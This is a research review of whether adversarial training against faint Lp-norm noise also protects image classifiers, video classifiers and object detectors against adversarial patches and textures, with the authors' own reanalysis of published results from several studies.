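# Whether Lp-norm adversarial training confers robustness to adversarial patches

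## Whole-image noise, patches, and training against each

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it, although a person would still read it correctly. Attackers on image models mainly do this either by adding noise too faint to notice across the whole image or by covering one small region with a conspicuous patch. The best-tested defense is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks the model while it learns and trains it to classify the attacked images correctly. Developers mostly use faint noise for this and limit its size using an Lp norm. Researchers disagree on how far such training also protects a model against patches. Some hold that the two kinds of robustness are separate, some that training on noise gives partial protection, and some that a model needs both attacks in its training.

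The disagreement matters in practice because an attacker in the physical world can seldom use faint noise. Most cameras cannot pick up such small changes, according to *Ti-Patch* (2024), a paper on printed attacks against video-quality metrics. Printed patterns are much easier to deploy. Tsui (2026), in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, described patterns for clothing and car wraps that the security researcher Bill Swearingen designs to hinder surveillance software. Two weeks later, Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, reported on a shirt by Simon Weckert with the same purpose. Patterns that cover a whole garment are related to patches but larger, and researchers often call them adversarial textures. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) applies the idea to models that control robots from camera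 images and written instructions, with one physical patch meant to work on many such models.

The robust models that people can download come from work on whole-image noise. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, and chose L∞ and L2 noise for it because researchers had studied those two most. The ranking still supplies much of the field with models. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) used four classifiers trained on L∞ noise and 17 more from the L∞ leaderboard.

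### What an attacker may change

A threat model defines what an attacker may change in an input and by how much, expressed formally as a set S of allowed changes. The image x is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and each δ in S is a list of the same length, with one change per value. The attacker may submit x + δ for any δ in S. A 224×224 color image, the usual size for models trained on the ImageNet photo collection, has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all.

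For noise, S contains every change whose size stays within a budget ε. Four measures of size are in common use:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single value.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- L0 is the number of values that differ at all. (It is not a true norm, since doubling every change leaves the count the same.)

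Suppose an attacker changes three values, by 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2. The L∞ size of the change is 0.2, the L2 size is 0.3, the L1 size is 0.5 and the L0 size is 3. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) uses three of these measures but acknowledges that none of them matches human perception perfectly. Researchers keep using them because they define the attacker's limits exactly.

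The budget must be small enough that no allowed change alters the correct answer. Croce and colleagues fixed ε at 4/255 for L∞ noise on ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 images in ten classes, they chose 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2. RobustBench has no single standard for L2 noise on ImageNet, but 3 is a common choice. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) used 3, as did *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) when comparing architectures. The ResNet models at the center of the 2022 study had L2 budgets from 0.25 to 5.

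Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under attack. Ideally, an image would count only if the model classified it correctly under every change in S, but nobody can check every change for a large network. Testers instead run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A published figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a model look safer than it is.

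### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work follows. Let f be the model, w its weights, y the correct label, and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. Training then aims at

min over w of E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

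where E stands for the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the allowed change that hurts the current model most. The outer minimum is the developer's: find weights for which even that worst change does little harm.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). For L∞ noise, PGD works as follows.

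1. Start from a random point within the budget around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Its sign shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Return any value that has left the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
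5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. With this budget, the attacker can change a value of 100 in the original image to anything between 92 and 108. If the random start is 97 and the gradient stays positive, the first five steps raise the value to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The sixth step would raise it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108, where it remains after the seventh.

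PGD for L2 noise differs from the L∞ version in its gradient step and its projection, and *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) describes both versions. For L2 noise, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign, so the pixel values that most affect the loss change the most. If the length of the total change then exceeds ε, the projection scales it down to ε.

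For each batch of images, the developer runs PGD on every image against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. The attacks have to be fresh each time because the weights keep changing. Seven PGD steps add seven gradient computations per batch, so adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training. PGD might miss a change in S that raises the loss much more, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. The final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers.

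If the loss is small for every change in S, the set of allowed changes, no allowed attack succeeds. But the training objective has no term for changes outside S, and a patch lies outside the S used to train nearly every model in the public rankings.

Randomized smoothing is a defense often compared with adversarial training. The model classifies many copies of an image, each with random Gaussian noise added, and the defense returns the most frequent answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that this answer cannot change within a certain L2 distance of the image. The guarantee does not require attacks during training.

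### Patches and patch training

An adversarial patch is a small contiguous region whose pixels the attacker may set freely. A mask m, with the value 1 inside the region and 0 everywhere else, marks its place. In the notation of Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, the attacked image is

x' = (1 − m)x + mδ

with the multiplication done value by value. Here δ stands for the patch's own colors and no longer for an amount added to the image. Outside the patch the formula returns x, and inside it returns δ.

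Subtracting x from both sides gives the change that the patch makes, m(δ − x). It is zero outside the mask. Inside, it can be anything that leaves a valid pixel value. These changes form a set of their own, and patch training is the objective of Mądry and colleagues with that set in place of S:

min over w of E[ max over m and δ of L(f((1 − m)x + mδ; w), y) ]

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make the same point for object detectors, which locate and label the objects in an image. Their patch objective is the L∞ objective with a mask added and a bound as large as 1. PGD also applies to patches, with the attacker updating only the values inside the mask and clipping them to the range from 0 to 1. Rao and colleagues also fill half of each training batch with clean images so that the model stays accurate on those too.

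Some methods called patch training are weaker than this. The most common one, according to *IPG* (2025), is to paste ready-made patches at random into the training data. Because these patches are not made against the model's current weights, the procedure is closer to data augmentation than to adversarial training in the sense used above.

The maximum in the patch objective runs over m as well as δ, because the attacker also decides where the patch goes. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) tested one 50×50 patch on an ordinary ImageNet classifier. It caused errors on 39% of images at random positions and on 84% at the worst position for each image. Running PGD at every position would be very slow, so researchers take shortcuts. Rao and colleagues start at a random position and, after each PGD step, shift the patch a few pixels if that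 raises the loss. They keep it out of the center of the image so that it cannot simply hide the object. In their rectangular occlusion attack (ROA), Wu and colleagues slide a plain gray rectangle across the image, fix it where it raises the loss most, and then run PGD inside it. A faster variant checks only the positions where the gradient is largest. In their face-recognition experiments, the rectangle covered about 10% of the image, and PGD could change each value inside it by at most half the full range, so the attacker could not choose the patch's contents with complete freedom.

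Patches also differ in how many images they have to fool. An image-specific patch is computed for one picture. A universal patch has to work on pictures the attacker has never seen, as a printed sticker must. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made the first of these for image classifiers by choosing the pattern p that maximizes

E[ log Pr(target class | image with p pasted in) ]

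where the average runs over training images, positions, and transformations such as rotation and scaling. In their demonstration a network identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker beside it, the network reported a toaster with 99% confidence. The averaging has a price, since a patch that must work everywhere has to be larger than one tailored to a single image and place. For training, Rao and colleagues prefer image-specific patches because they are the stronger attack, and they cite earlier evidence that a model trained on them also resists universal ones better.

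The toaster sticker is a targeted attack, which succeeds only if the model gives the answer the attacker chose, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) shows that the two are mathematically similar. A targeted attacker minimizes the loss for the chosen label, while an untargeted attacker maximizes the loss for the true label. Defenders generally train on untargeted attacks because they cannot know which answer an attacker will want. The type of attack also affects how to interpret test results, because a sticker that fails to produce "toaster" may still have stopped the model from recognizing the banana.

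### How large the changes are

Pintor and colleagues use a 50×50 patch on a 224×224 color image. The patch covers 5% of the image and contains 7,500 values. Each value can change by at most 1, so the L2 length of the change can reach √7,500, or about 87. L∞ noise at 4/255 can change all 150,528 values in the image, but its L2 length can reach only √150,528 × 4/255, or about 6.

| Allowed change | Values it can touch | Largest change to one value | Largest L2 length | Largest L1 sum |
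|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50×50 patch | 7,500 | 1 | 87 | 7,500 |
| L∞ noise, ε = 4/255 | 150,528 | 0.016 | 6.1 | about 2,360 |
| L2 noise, ε = 3 | 150,528 | 1 | 3 | about 1,160 |

The L2 distance reaches 87 only if the patch turns every value it covers from black to white or the reverse. Over a mid-gray background, no value can change by more than 0.5, so the maximum falls to 43, which is still 14 times the usual L2 budget of 3. That budget is enough to fully reverse three pixels. Spread evenly, it allows a change of about 9/255 per value over the area of the patch, or about 2/255 over the whole image.

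The patch is larger than the noise by every measure in the table except the number of values it changes. L∞ noise at 4/255 may alter all 150,528 values in the image, including the 95% that the patch attacker must leave alone, but the patch attacker may change a value by as much as 1, about 64 times the L∞ budget. Neither set of perturbations therefore contains the other, and the same is true of patches and L2 noise at 3. The sets overlap only in patches faint enough to stay within the noise budget. L0 is the only norm that accommodates patches comfortably, since every 50×50 patch changes at most 7,500 values. But an L0 attacker may change that many values anywhere in the image, not just in one contiguous block.

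Raising the noise budget until it covers the patch does not work either. An L∞ budget of 1 would allow every possible image. Even at 0.5, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker could turn any picture uniform gray, leaving nothing for a classifier to identify. An L2 budget of 87 would allow every value to change at once by more than a fifth of the full range. Any protection that noise training gives against patches must therefore come from how the trained model responds to changes beyond its budget. Researchers can calculate that response exactly for a linear classifier but must measure it for a deep network.

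## The view that the two kinds of robustness are separate

Some researchers hold that adversarial training protects a model against the kind of attack used in training and little else. If they are right, a model with L∞ training should be about as easy to fool with a patch as an undefended model, and patch training should give almost no protection against faint noise. The training objective makes this plausible, but a network could still learn something from noise that happens to help against patches, so only experiments can settle the question.

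A fair experiment needs a model that resists the attack it was trained against, an attack from the other family, and an undefended model for comparison. Two studies meet these requirements and test each kind of training against the other kind of attack. Wu and colleagues used photographs of faces and road signs, while Lo and Patel used video clips in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020).

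### Patch training without a comparison

Patch training is slightly older than either study. Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018), in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, described what they believed was the first defense against adversarial patches. They treated training as a game between a classifier and a "conman", who makes universal patches. In each round, the classifier trains for 5,000 steps on clean images and on images carrying the patches from all earlier rounds. The conman then optimizes a new patch against the updated classifier.

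Unlike ordinary adversarial training, this method continues to train the model on old attacks. Pérolat and colleagues considered making a new universal attack for every batch but ruled it out as impractical, because a universal attack takes several orders of magnitude longer to compute than an image-specific one.

They tested the method on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. The patches were round, with a diameter of 0.4 times the image width on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 times on ImageNet, so they covered about 13% and 20% of the image. After each round they measured accuracy under the newest patch, which the classifier had not yet trained on. On both data sets the patch-trained model was more accurate under attack than an ordinary model, but on CIFAR-100 it was slightly less accurate on clean images.

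In these patch experiments, Pérolat and colleagues compared their defense only with the ordinary model. They knew of no other defense designed for patches. They did not test L∞ training against patches, so their results don't show whether it would have done as well.

The paper does use L∞ training elsewhere, in a test against universal noise spread over the whole image. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255, it gave no robustness at all. A universal noise pattern within the budget is also one of the changes that an image-specific attacker may make, so a model that withstood every change of that size would withstand the universal pattern too. The result therefore doesn't show that robustness to one attack fails to carry over to another. Pérolat and colleagues attribute the failure to the budget, which was twice the usual 8/255. The result is evidence about L∞ training at large budgets and has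 little bearing on patches.

### Three physical attacks on faces and road signs

Wu and colleagues made the missing comparison a year later. For faces they used photographs of ten celebrities from the VGGFace collection and a large network already trained for face recognition. For road signs they used LISA, a collection of American traffic signs, with a much smaller network. They then compared several defenses on each task:

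- L∞ training with a fixed budget
- L∞ training with a budget that rises during training, so that the model meets weak attacks before strong ones
- randomized smoothing
- ROA training, which uses their own rectangular occlusion attack

The tests used attacks from earlier work by other researchers. In the eyeglass attack, the attacker may recolor only the frames of a pair of glasses on the person's face. In the stop-sign attack, the attacker may color only a few sticker-shaped areas on the sign. The third attack was the universal patch of Brown and colleagues, the method behind the toaster sticker. All three make large changes to only a small part of the image.

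The attacks ran on digital images, and researchers call them "physically realizable" because an attacker could in principle print the result. Digital attacks should be harder to defend against than physical ones. In *FACESEC*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the earlier study, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out that a digital attacker works under fewer constraints than one who must print a pattern and have a camera photograph it. They therefore treat robustness to digital attacks as a lower bound on robustness to physical ones.

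ROA training is not tailored to these attacks, since a single rectangle resembles neither glasses nor a group of stickers. If it works against them, the model must have learned something about conspicuous local changes in general.

### Eyeglasses and stop signs

Results for the eyeglass attack on faces are a good fit for the view that the two kinds of robustness are separate. Wu and colleagues found that L∞ training and smoothing gave very limited protection against the attack, while ROA training gave a great deal. Tong and colleagues later reported an 80% improvement from ROA training.

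The stop-sign results are less one-sided. After 1,000 steps of the attack, the undefended model classified 25% of the signs correctly, compared with 42.5% for L∞ training, 62.5% for smoothing and 90.5% for ROA training. ROA training was clearly the best defense, but "very limited effectiveness", the phrase in the paper's abstract, is a harsh description of the other two, since both improved on the undefended model.

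The test set contained only 40 signs, so each sign is worth 2.5 percentage points. The undefended model got 10 right and the L∞-trained model 17. If the two results are treated as independent samples, a 95% confidence interval for the gap between them runs from about −3 to 38 points, which means the benefit of L∞ training could be large or could be luck. The lead of ROA training over smoothing is more secure, with an interval of roughly 10 to 46 points. All the models faced the same 40 signs, so a sign-by-sign comparison would be more precise than either of these estimates. (The figure of 90.5% does not correspond to a whole number of signs out of 40. It may be an average over several runs, or a small slip.)

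### Universal patches of different sizes

The results were most mixed for the universal patch. On faces, L∞ training hurt when the patch was small and helped when it was large. With a patch covering 5% of the image, an L∞-trained model scored 48% and the undefended model 81%. At 10%, some of the L∞-trained models beat the undefended one. At 20%, L∞ training was ahead by 24% to 10%.

| Attack in Wu and colleagues' tests | No defense | L∞ training |
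|---|---|---|
| Stickers on stop signs, 1,000 steps | 25% | 42.5% |
| Universal patch on faces, 5% of the image | 81% | 48% |
| Universal patch on faces, 20% of the image | 10% | 24% |
| Universal patch on road signs, 10% of the image | 59% | 70% |

The results on faces give little support for L∞ training at either end of the range. At 5%, the patch did little damage to the undefended model, which scored 33 points higher than the L∞-trained one. Some of that gap may come from the drop in clean-image accuracy that L∞ training usually causes, although 33 points would be a large drop. At 20%, the undefended model did no better than a model that gives every face the same name, which would score about 10% because the data covers ten people. The L∞-trained model did better than that but still misidentified three faces in four.

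On road signs, L∞ training helped at a patch size where the models still worked. With a patch covering 10% of the image, the L∞-trained model scored 70% and the undefended model 59%. L∞-trained models therefore outscored undefended ones in three of the four comparisons in the table. These results are inconsistent with a strict version of the view, in which L∞ training does nothing against patches, but they fit a weaker version in which the benefit is small, varies with the task and patch size, and falls well short of what patch training achieves.

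Rao and colleagues cautioned that this test used only universal patches, not the stronger image-specific ones. All the table's figures for universal patches would probably be lower with image-specific patches. The table doesn't show whether the two columns would fall by the same amount, so the 11-point advantage on road signs could shrink or vanish.

Wu and colleagues showed that the L∞-trained models that failed against patches did resist the whole-image noise used in their training. This ruled out bad training as the cause of the failure. On faces, the robustness from L∞ training did not extend to the eyeglass frames.

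### ROA training against faint noise

Wu and colleagues also tested the reverse, attacking their ROA-trained models with L∞ noise. On faces, ROA training gave no protection against the noise, as the view predicts, even though it had worked very well against the eyeglass frames.

On road signs, ROA training did help against noise. With a noise budget of 4/255, the ROA-trained models scored about 77% to 80%, compared with 62% for the undefended model. L∞ training brought a smaller gain against universal patches on the same task.

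Differences between the two tasks may explain some of this. The undefended sign classifier still got 62% right at 4/255, which is unusual. The undefended network in Lo and Patel's video study scored 3.3% at the same budget. Road signs are simple shapes designed to be told apart, which may be why the classifier was already fairly resistant to noise before adversarial training. Many of its remaining errors may have been near misses that a modest improvement of any kind could correct. If so, the road-sign results reflect an easy task more than a link between robustness to patches and robustness to noise, but Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

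Later authors tend to cite only half of these findings. Lo and Patel, for instance, wrote in their survey of earlier work that ROA training fails against Lp noise, which is true of the face experiments but not the sign experiments.

### Differences among physical attacks

The view that there are two separate kinds of robustness assumes that a model robust to one attack of a given kind will also be robust to others of that kind. ROA training protected models against eyeglass frames and stickers, which suggests that robustness to one conspicuous local change brings robustness to others. Tong and colleagues tested this more widely and found that robustness to one such change often does not bring robustness to others.

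They trained five face-recognition networks to identify 100 people, retrained each with ROA training, and attacked them in three ways. One attack used the eyeglass frames again. Another put rectangular stickers on the cheeks and forehead, covering about 20% of the image. The third printed a coarse 16-by-8 grid of colors on a face mask, because cloth cannot hold a fine pattern. The attacker could set the colors freely and ran 200 steps per image. Before the retraining, each attack succeeded on more than 90% of the test images for every network when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

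After the retraining, the mask attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five networks. These included VGGFace, the type of network for which Wu and colleagues had developed the defense, even though it now correctly classified more than 70% of faces with adversarial glasses or stickers. On FaceNet, which has a different design, ROA training cut the mask attack's success rate from 100% to 24% but was considerably less effective against glasses and stickers.

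A mask hides the nose and mouth whatever colors it has, but this is unlikely to be the only reason masks are hard to defend against, because the same masks hid the same parts of the face in the FaceNet test. The design of the network evidently affects which attacks the training protects against. The test set was small, with one image per person, but a fall from 100% to 24% is far too large to be due to chance.

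This evidence supports the view that the two kinds of robustness are separate, because it fits the general principle that a model learns to resist the attacks it trains on. But it also complicates that view by suggesting that "robustness to patches" may be too broad a category, since a model can be robust to glasses but not to masks. If robustness often fails to carry over from one physical attack to another, its failure to carry over from noise to patches is less remarkable.

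### Four attacks on video

Lo and Patel provide the most systematic evidence, because they trained a separate model on each of four attacks and tested every model on all four. They used UCF-101, a set of 13,320 short videos of 101 kinds of human action, and converted each video to 40 frames of 112×112 pixels. Every model was a 3D ResNeXt-101 classifier, which processes a stack of frames together, and started from weights already trained on other video.

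The attacks were as follows.

- PGD noise changes every value in every frame by up to 4/255.
- ROA fills a 30×30 rectangle in each frame, about 7% of the picture.
- Adversarial framing fills a border 10 pixels wide around each frame, leaving the middle untouched. The border takes up about a third of the picture.
- The scattered-pixel attack, which Lo and Patel designed and called salt-and-pepper, picks 100 pixels at random in each frame, less than 1% of the picture.

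In the last three attacks, the attacker may set the chosen pixels to any value. The attacker knows the model's weights and computes a new attack for every video. The table gives the percentage of videos classified correctly. Union accuracy is the percentage of videos that a model classifies correctly in every column, including the one without an attack.

| Training | No attack | PGD noise | ROA | Framing | Scattered pixels | Union |
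|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 89.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| PGD noise (L∞ training) | 78.6 | 49.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 67.1 | 0.3 |
| ROA | 82.6 | 12.5 | 69.0 | 54.0 | 17.6 | 7.9 |
| Framing | 84.6 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 2.1 |
| Scattered pixels | 83.5 | 36.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 69.5 | 0.2 |

Each model does best against the attack it was trained on. L∞ training raises accuracy under noise from 3.3% to 49.0%. Under ROA, the same model's accuracy is ten times the undefended figure but still only 5.0%. Against framing, it scores 0.6%, which is lower than the undefended model and lower than the roughly 1% expected from random guessing among 101 classes.

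In the other direction, ROA training raises accuracy under ROA from 0.5% to 69.0% and under noise from 3.3% to 12.5%. The gain under noise is about nine points, twice what L∞ training gains under ROA, but the model still misclassifies seven in eight videos under noise, so it is not robust to noise. For training on a single attack, ROA gives the best worst-case result, with a union accuracy of 7.9%, compared with 2.1% or less for the other four models. Lo and Patel also trained models on noise and ROA together, and these had much better union accuracy.

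They interpret the matrix as showing two groups of attacks, one with noise and scattered pixels and the other with ROA and framing. On this interpretation, training on one attack protects against its own group and hardly at all against the other. The results for L∞, scattered-pixel and ROA training fit this well, with the ROA-trained model scoring 54.0% against framing. The model trained on framing does not fit, since it scores 80.5% against framing but only 3.9% against ROA, although both attacks fill a contiguous region with arbitrary colors.

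Robustness carries over from ROA to framing but not the other way, probably because the border is always in the same place. A model trained against framing can learn to ignore the edges of the picture, which does not help when the attacker puts a rectangle in the middle. A model trained on rectangles in random places cannot rely on any fixed region. If so, this suggests that the grouping reflects what each attack forces a model to learn more than a natural division between two kinds of attack.

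Large changes to single values are not enough to defeat L∞ training, so they do not by themselves explain why it fails against patches. The L∞-trained model saw changes of at most 4/255 in training. Scattered pixels can change by the full range, yet the model still scores 67.1% against them, close to the 69.5% of the model trained on that attack. The rectangle differs from the scattered pixels in being contiguous and in covering 900 pixels per frame instead of 100. The experiment varies both at once, so it does not show which matters more.

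### Internal statistics as an explanation

Lo and Patel propose a mechanism based on batch normalization layers. These layers, found in many image and video networks, rescale the network's internal signals using the average and spread of those signals on the training data. According to Lo and Patel, clean images, faint noise and patches produce different statistics, so a layer tuned to one is wrong for the others. They built a network with separate normalization layers for clean inputs, Lp attacks and physical attacks, and found that it resisted both kinds of attack far better than any model in the matrix.

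That success is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it, because the network also trained on both kinds of attack. The explanation also assumes that attacks in the same group produce similar statistics. Framing-trained models fail against ROA, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption unless a patch's position also changes the statistics.

### How far the video results can be trusted

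The attacks in the video study were fairly weak. PGD ran for only five steps in both training and testing. To save computation, Lo and Patel also left out the search for the worst position, which is half of the original ROA method, and placed the rectangle at random in each frame.

These shortcuts matter more for some results in the matrix than for others. The L∞-trained model's 5.0% under ROA is already so low that a better attack wouldn't change the conclusion. The ROA-trained model's 69.0% is less certain, because an attack that searched for the worst position might lower it considerably. The same model's 12.5% under noise could also fall toward the undefended level if the attack took more steps. Stronger attacks would therefore probably make L∞ training and ROA training look even more separate in the results that matter most for this view, but would also make ROA training look less effective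 against patches.

Lo and Patel repeated their comparison of multi-attack defenses on a second video set, a second network and CIFAR-10 images, but they reported the full matrix of results for models trained against a single attack only for UCF-101 and one network. Wu and colleagues' results differed considerably between faces and road signs, so a single matrix cannot show that the pattern holds elsewhere.

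Four years later, the same two researchers tested an existing video defense called OUDefend in *Adaptive Batch Normalization Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Lo and Patel, 2024). OUDefend combines adversarial training on L∞ noise with a component that filters noise out of the network's internal signals. They again used the UCF-101 data set, but with a noise budget of only 1/255 and a rectangle covering 10% of each frame.

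| Model | No attack | PGD noise | ROA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 93.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| OUDefend | 62.0 | 58.6 | 13.6 |

Noise lowered OUDefend's accuracy only slightly, from 62.0% to 58.6%, but ROA lowered it to 13.6%. Lo and Patel cite this as an example of a general rule that adversarial training typically protects only against the attack used in training. The rule is broadly right here, but the raw figures understate the protection because OUDefend's clean accuracy is 31 points lower than the undefended model's. Under ROA, OUDefend keeps about 22% of its clean accuracy, whereas the undefended model keeps about 8%. By that measure, noise training did improve robustness to ROA, but by far too little to make the model safe.

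The main defense in the 2024 paper trains only on clean videos, without adversarial training, and takes its normalization statistics from a second network. It scored well below OUDefend under noise (43.4%) but well above it under ROA (24.4%). A method trained without any attacks therefore protected the classifier against rectangles better than one trained on noise. The result also gives some support to the idea that internal statistics matter, since the borrowed statistics are the main difference between this defense and an ordinary model.

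All of these experiments used classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image or clip. Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that L∞ training can make object detectors more robust to patches.

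## The view that Lp training gives partial protection against patches

Researchers who take this view claim that Lp training makes a model harder to fool with a patch than it would be with no defense. They do not claim that the model resists patches as well as it resists the noise it trained on. Even a modest gain would be useful, because most downloadable robust models were trained on noise alone.

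Wu and colleagues had already found gains of this kind on road signs, but with a small test set and an easy task. Later studies tested object detectors and ImageNet classifiers.

### Detectors, attacks and training

Li and colleagues developed PBCAT to train object detectors on patches and noise together. For comparison, they ran the same attacks on undefended detectors and on detectors with L∞ training alone. The difference in results between those two is the best recent evidence for partial protection.

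They tested three object detector designs. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then labels each region and adjusts its bounding box. FCOS predicts labels and boxes in a single stage. DN-DETR is a transformer, a network in which each part of an image can influence how every other part is processed. All three were trained on MS-COCO, which has 118,287 training photographs showing 80 kinds of object.

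The results are in AP50, a form of average precision that runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half.

Li and colleagues used four attacks.

- PGDPatch computes a new square patch for each object in a COCO photograph. The patch covers 1% to 5% of the object's box.
- AdvPatch is a universal patch that hides people from a detector. The test used photographs from the Inria Person data set.
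- AdvTexture is a repeating pattern for clothing that works from many viewing angles.
- AdvCaT is also a clothing pattern, but the attacker has to make it look like ordinary camouflage.

The last two are adversarial textures, which cover most of a person's clothes, so only PGDPatch and AdvPatch directly test robustness to patches. For the textures, Li and colleagues rendered a 3D figure in the adversarial outfit and placed it in background photographs. They optimized the pattern on 376 backgrounds and tested it on another 130.

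All the attacks were digital and adaptive. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and optimizes the attack against the defended model, so a defense cannot succeed merely by being unexpected.

One of the L∞-trained detectors comes from *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023), which shares two authors with the PBCAT paper. A detector's backbone is the part that extracts features from the image, and developers usually train it first as an ImageNet classifier. Li, Chen and Hu started with a backbone already L∞-trained on ImageNet. They then L∞-trained the whole detector on COCO with a budget of 4/255, updating the backbone at a tenth of the normal rate to preserve its robustness. To save time, they used each gradient computation both to improve the attack and to update the weights.

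The other detector used MTD, an older L∞ training method that attacks either the loss for mislabeling objects or the loss for misplacing their boxes, whichever is larger. The detector's backbone had only ordinary training on ImageNet.

### Results for Faster R-CNN

| Faster R-CNN | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | Clean renderings | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
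| L∞ training, robust backbone | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| L∞ training with MTD, ordinary backbone | 92.3 | 54.6 | 89.4 | 1.4 | 34.5 |

Under AdvPatch, two L∞-trained detectors scored 17 to 19 AP50 points higher than the undefended detector, though neither was trained on patches. On clean photographs they scored at most 4 points lower. Both also did far better against AdvCaT, but only the one with the robust backbone resisted AdvTexture.

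The backbone could plausibly explain that last difference, since it strongly affects robustness to noise. On PASCAL VOC, a smaller dataset with 20 object classes, Li, Chen and Hu attacked MTD-trained versions of Faster R-CNN with noise of 8/255. AP50 was 18.2 with an ordinary backbone and 30.8 with their own recipe. Greater robustness to noise may therefore have improved robustness to AdvTexture, but it barely helped against AdvPatch, where the two detectors are 1.5 points apart. The detectors also differ in the loss that the training attack maximized, so the comparison does not isolate the backbone.

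On COCO, L∞ training with the robust backbone raised AP50 by about 12 points under PGDPatch (from 18.4 to 30.7) and by about 25 points under noise of 4/255, the kind used in training (from 0.1 to 25.5). The L∞-trained detector scored higher under the patches only because they were a milder attack, as the undefended detector's scores show.

L∞ training also lowered accuracy on clean images when the detectors had to find all 80 kinds of object in COCO, a loss that had not shown up in the tests on photographs of people. Faster R-CNN's clean AP50 fell from 62.2 to 49.3, and the losses for FCOS and DN-DETR were similar. Under PGDPatch, the L∞-trained Faster R-CNN kept about 62% of its clean score, while the undefended one kept about 30%.

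### Comparison with defenses designed for patches

Li and colleagues also tested ten defenses that do not use adversarial training. Some find and erase suspicious regions before the detector processes the image, and others suppress abnormal signals inside the network. According to the paper, L∞ training outperformed all ten, even though most of them were designed for patches.

The paper's own results contradict the claim for AdvPatch. Jedi, which finds and removes patches by measuring local entropy, scored 64.4, and SAC, which locates patches and removes them, scored 57.1. The L∞-trained detectors scored 56.1 and 54.6, ahead of the other eight defenses but behind these two. (The text also names SAC as the best of the ten, although Jedi scored seven points higher.)

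The claim is correct for textures if it refers to the detector with the robust backbone, which scored 30.5 and 39.6 against the two textures. None of the ten defenses scored above 6.0 against either. The MTD-trained detector beat all ten defenses against AdvCaT, but it scored 1.4 against AdvTexture, and six of the defenses scored higher.

Jedi's lead may partly reflect a weaker attack. If so, its true score is below 64.4. An adaptive attacker needs gradients that pass through the whole defense, and erasing part of an image tends to block them. An L∞-trained detector has no erasing step, so the attacker can use its gradients directly.

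### Results for FCOS and DN-DETR

The gains were less consistent for the other two designs. The table shows AP50 without a defense and then with L∞ training, always using Li, Chen and Hu's recipe.

| Detector | PGDPatch | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 18.4 → 30.7 | 37.3 → 56.1 | 0.2 → 30.5 | 0.3 → 39.6 |
| FCOS | 17.6 → 26.7 | 53.9 → 29.9 | 0.0 → 30.1 | 0.1 → 17.7 |
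| DN-DETR | 7.3 → 32.0 | 2.4 → 23.5 | 0.3 → 0.0 | 2.8 → 0.1 |

L∞ training improved nine of the twelve results. The largest drop was for FCOS under AdvPatch, where AP50 fell by 24 points. DN-DETR gained 21 points under AdvPatch but had essentially no protection from either texture.

A weak attack may explain some of the drop for FCOS. AdvPatch left the undefended detectors with scores from 2.4 to 53.9, a far wider range than PGDPatch did. Undefended FCOS had the 53.9, but it was about as vulnerable to PGDPatch as undefended Faster R-CNN, so it does not seem unusually robust. More likely, AdvPatch failed to find a good universal patch for it, in which case 53.9 overstates its robustness. The L∞-trained FCOS would still be vulnerable, because AdvPatch cut its score to 29.9 and a better attack could only lower that figure.

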